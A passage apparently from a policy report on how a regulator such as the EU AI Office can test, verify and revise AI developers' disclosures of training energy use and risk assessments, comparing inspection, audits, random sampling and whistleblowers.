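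For energy, the regulator should also give two teams of engineers the same logs and invoices and ask each for figures A and B, because agreement between readers doesn't show that developers would calculate the same number. If one team reports 9,500 MWh and the other 6,800, they have probably interpreted the boundary differently, even if both answers look adequate on the form. To test the risk fields, the regulator should have an official read several completed summaries and say which ones to question and why. If the official never uses a field, the regulator can probably drop it.

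### Finding false answers

| Check | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inspecting documents | Regulator's staff time | The developer wrote many of the documents, and some work may leave no record |
| Independent audit | Auditor's fees and months of the developer's time | An auditor that the developer pays may want to keep the client |
| Random sampling | Engineers who can recalculate figures from raw logs | Usually misses a single false record |
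| Whistleblowers | Little for the regulator, possibly a career for the employee | The regulator can't plan on getting a report, and employees may know only part of the story |

Document inspection suits energy use because companies the developer doesn't control hold some of the evidence. The AI Office could compare the developer's figures with invoices from its electricity supplier or cloud provider. Reports from data centres might help too. *AI energy consumption and data centre rating under spotlight* (Jones, 2026) reports that the EU has consulted on a rating scheme for data centres, but a European scheme would probably do little to check models trained in the United States.

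The AI Office can evaluate models as well as review documents. In 2026 the European Commission drafted detailed rules for evaluating general-purpose models. The draft would let the Commission request access to source code, model weights and infrastructure and appoint independent experts, according to LexisNexis' *Commission consults on EU AI Act implementing regulation for evaluations and proceedings*. Officials could then repeat a risk test instead of only reading about it, but each evaluation would need scarce specialists and a lot of computing power.

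Random sampling is good at finding common mistakes. If a tenth of a developer's energy records are wrong and the regulator checks 20 at random, it has an 88% chance of finding at least one error. If only one record out of 200 is false, the chance falls to 10%. The regulator should therefore also check some records that look odd, such as those from a month with high electricity bills and little reported training.

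Auditing matters more for risk assessments than for energy figures, because someone has to judge whether a test was serious. The kind of auditor Illinois will require from 2028 could check Alder's 50 attempts against its logs and interview the testers. But if an auditor only checks whether a developer followed its own safety framework, a developer with a weak framework can pass easily. The fields would give the auditor more to check, particularly the date of the threshold and the changes to the model after the test.

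Whistleblowers may be the only practical way to learn about a test that a developer ran but did not report. If Alder tested its model twice and reported only the better result, the published fields would all be accurate. An employee who saw both results could tell the regulator which logs to request. Regulators can make such reports more likely by protecting employees from retaliation and by requiring the developer to list every test it ran, so that leaving one out is clearly a false statement.

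### When to change an indicator

Indicators go out of date at different speeds. The unit for energy is stable, but the list of activities whose energy use counts may not last three years. BLOOM's developers didn't have to decide how to count reinforcement learning for reasoning. The reasoning version of the larger Olmo 3 model used 17 times as much energy after the shared stages of training as the version without long reasoning. A regulator could review the energy indicator every three years, but the risk fields probably need a review every year.

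| Way to change an indicator | Main cost | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Amend the statute | Long negotiations | Too slow for technical details |
| Issue a binding rule | Months of consultation and possible lawsuits | Works only if the statute gives a regulator the power |
| Update the form or its notes | A few weeks of staff time | May not bind developers, and frequent changes confuse them |
| Give the indicator an expiry date | A full review on a fixed schedule | A useful indicator lapses if the review is late |

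For energy, the Commission could put the method in a binding rule under Article 53(5) and keep the examples and the list of chips' maximum power in notes that it updates more often. An expiry date suits the risk fields better, because officials would have to show that they still use those fields.

The regulator should review an indicator immediately, rather than wait for a scheduled review, if a third of developers answer "unknown" or two trained readers often disagree when applying it. An indicator that every developer passes may also be ready to retire, unless developers would stop disclosing the information without the rule.

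Every revision makes it harder to compare years, as happened with the Index in 2025. A regulator can avoid this by asking for one year's figures under both the old and the new rules. If the Commission moved synthetic data from figure B to figure A, for example, Olmo 3's final-run figure would rise from about 1,900 MWh to about 4,000, although its developers had used no more electricity. Having both figures would let the Commission see that the increase came from the rule change.
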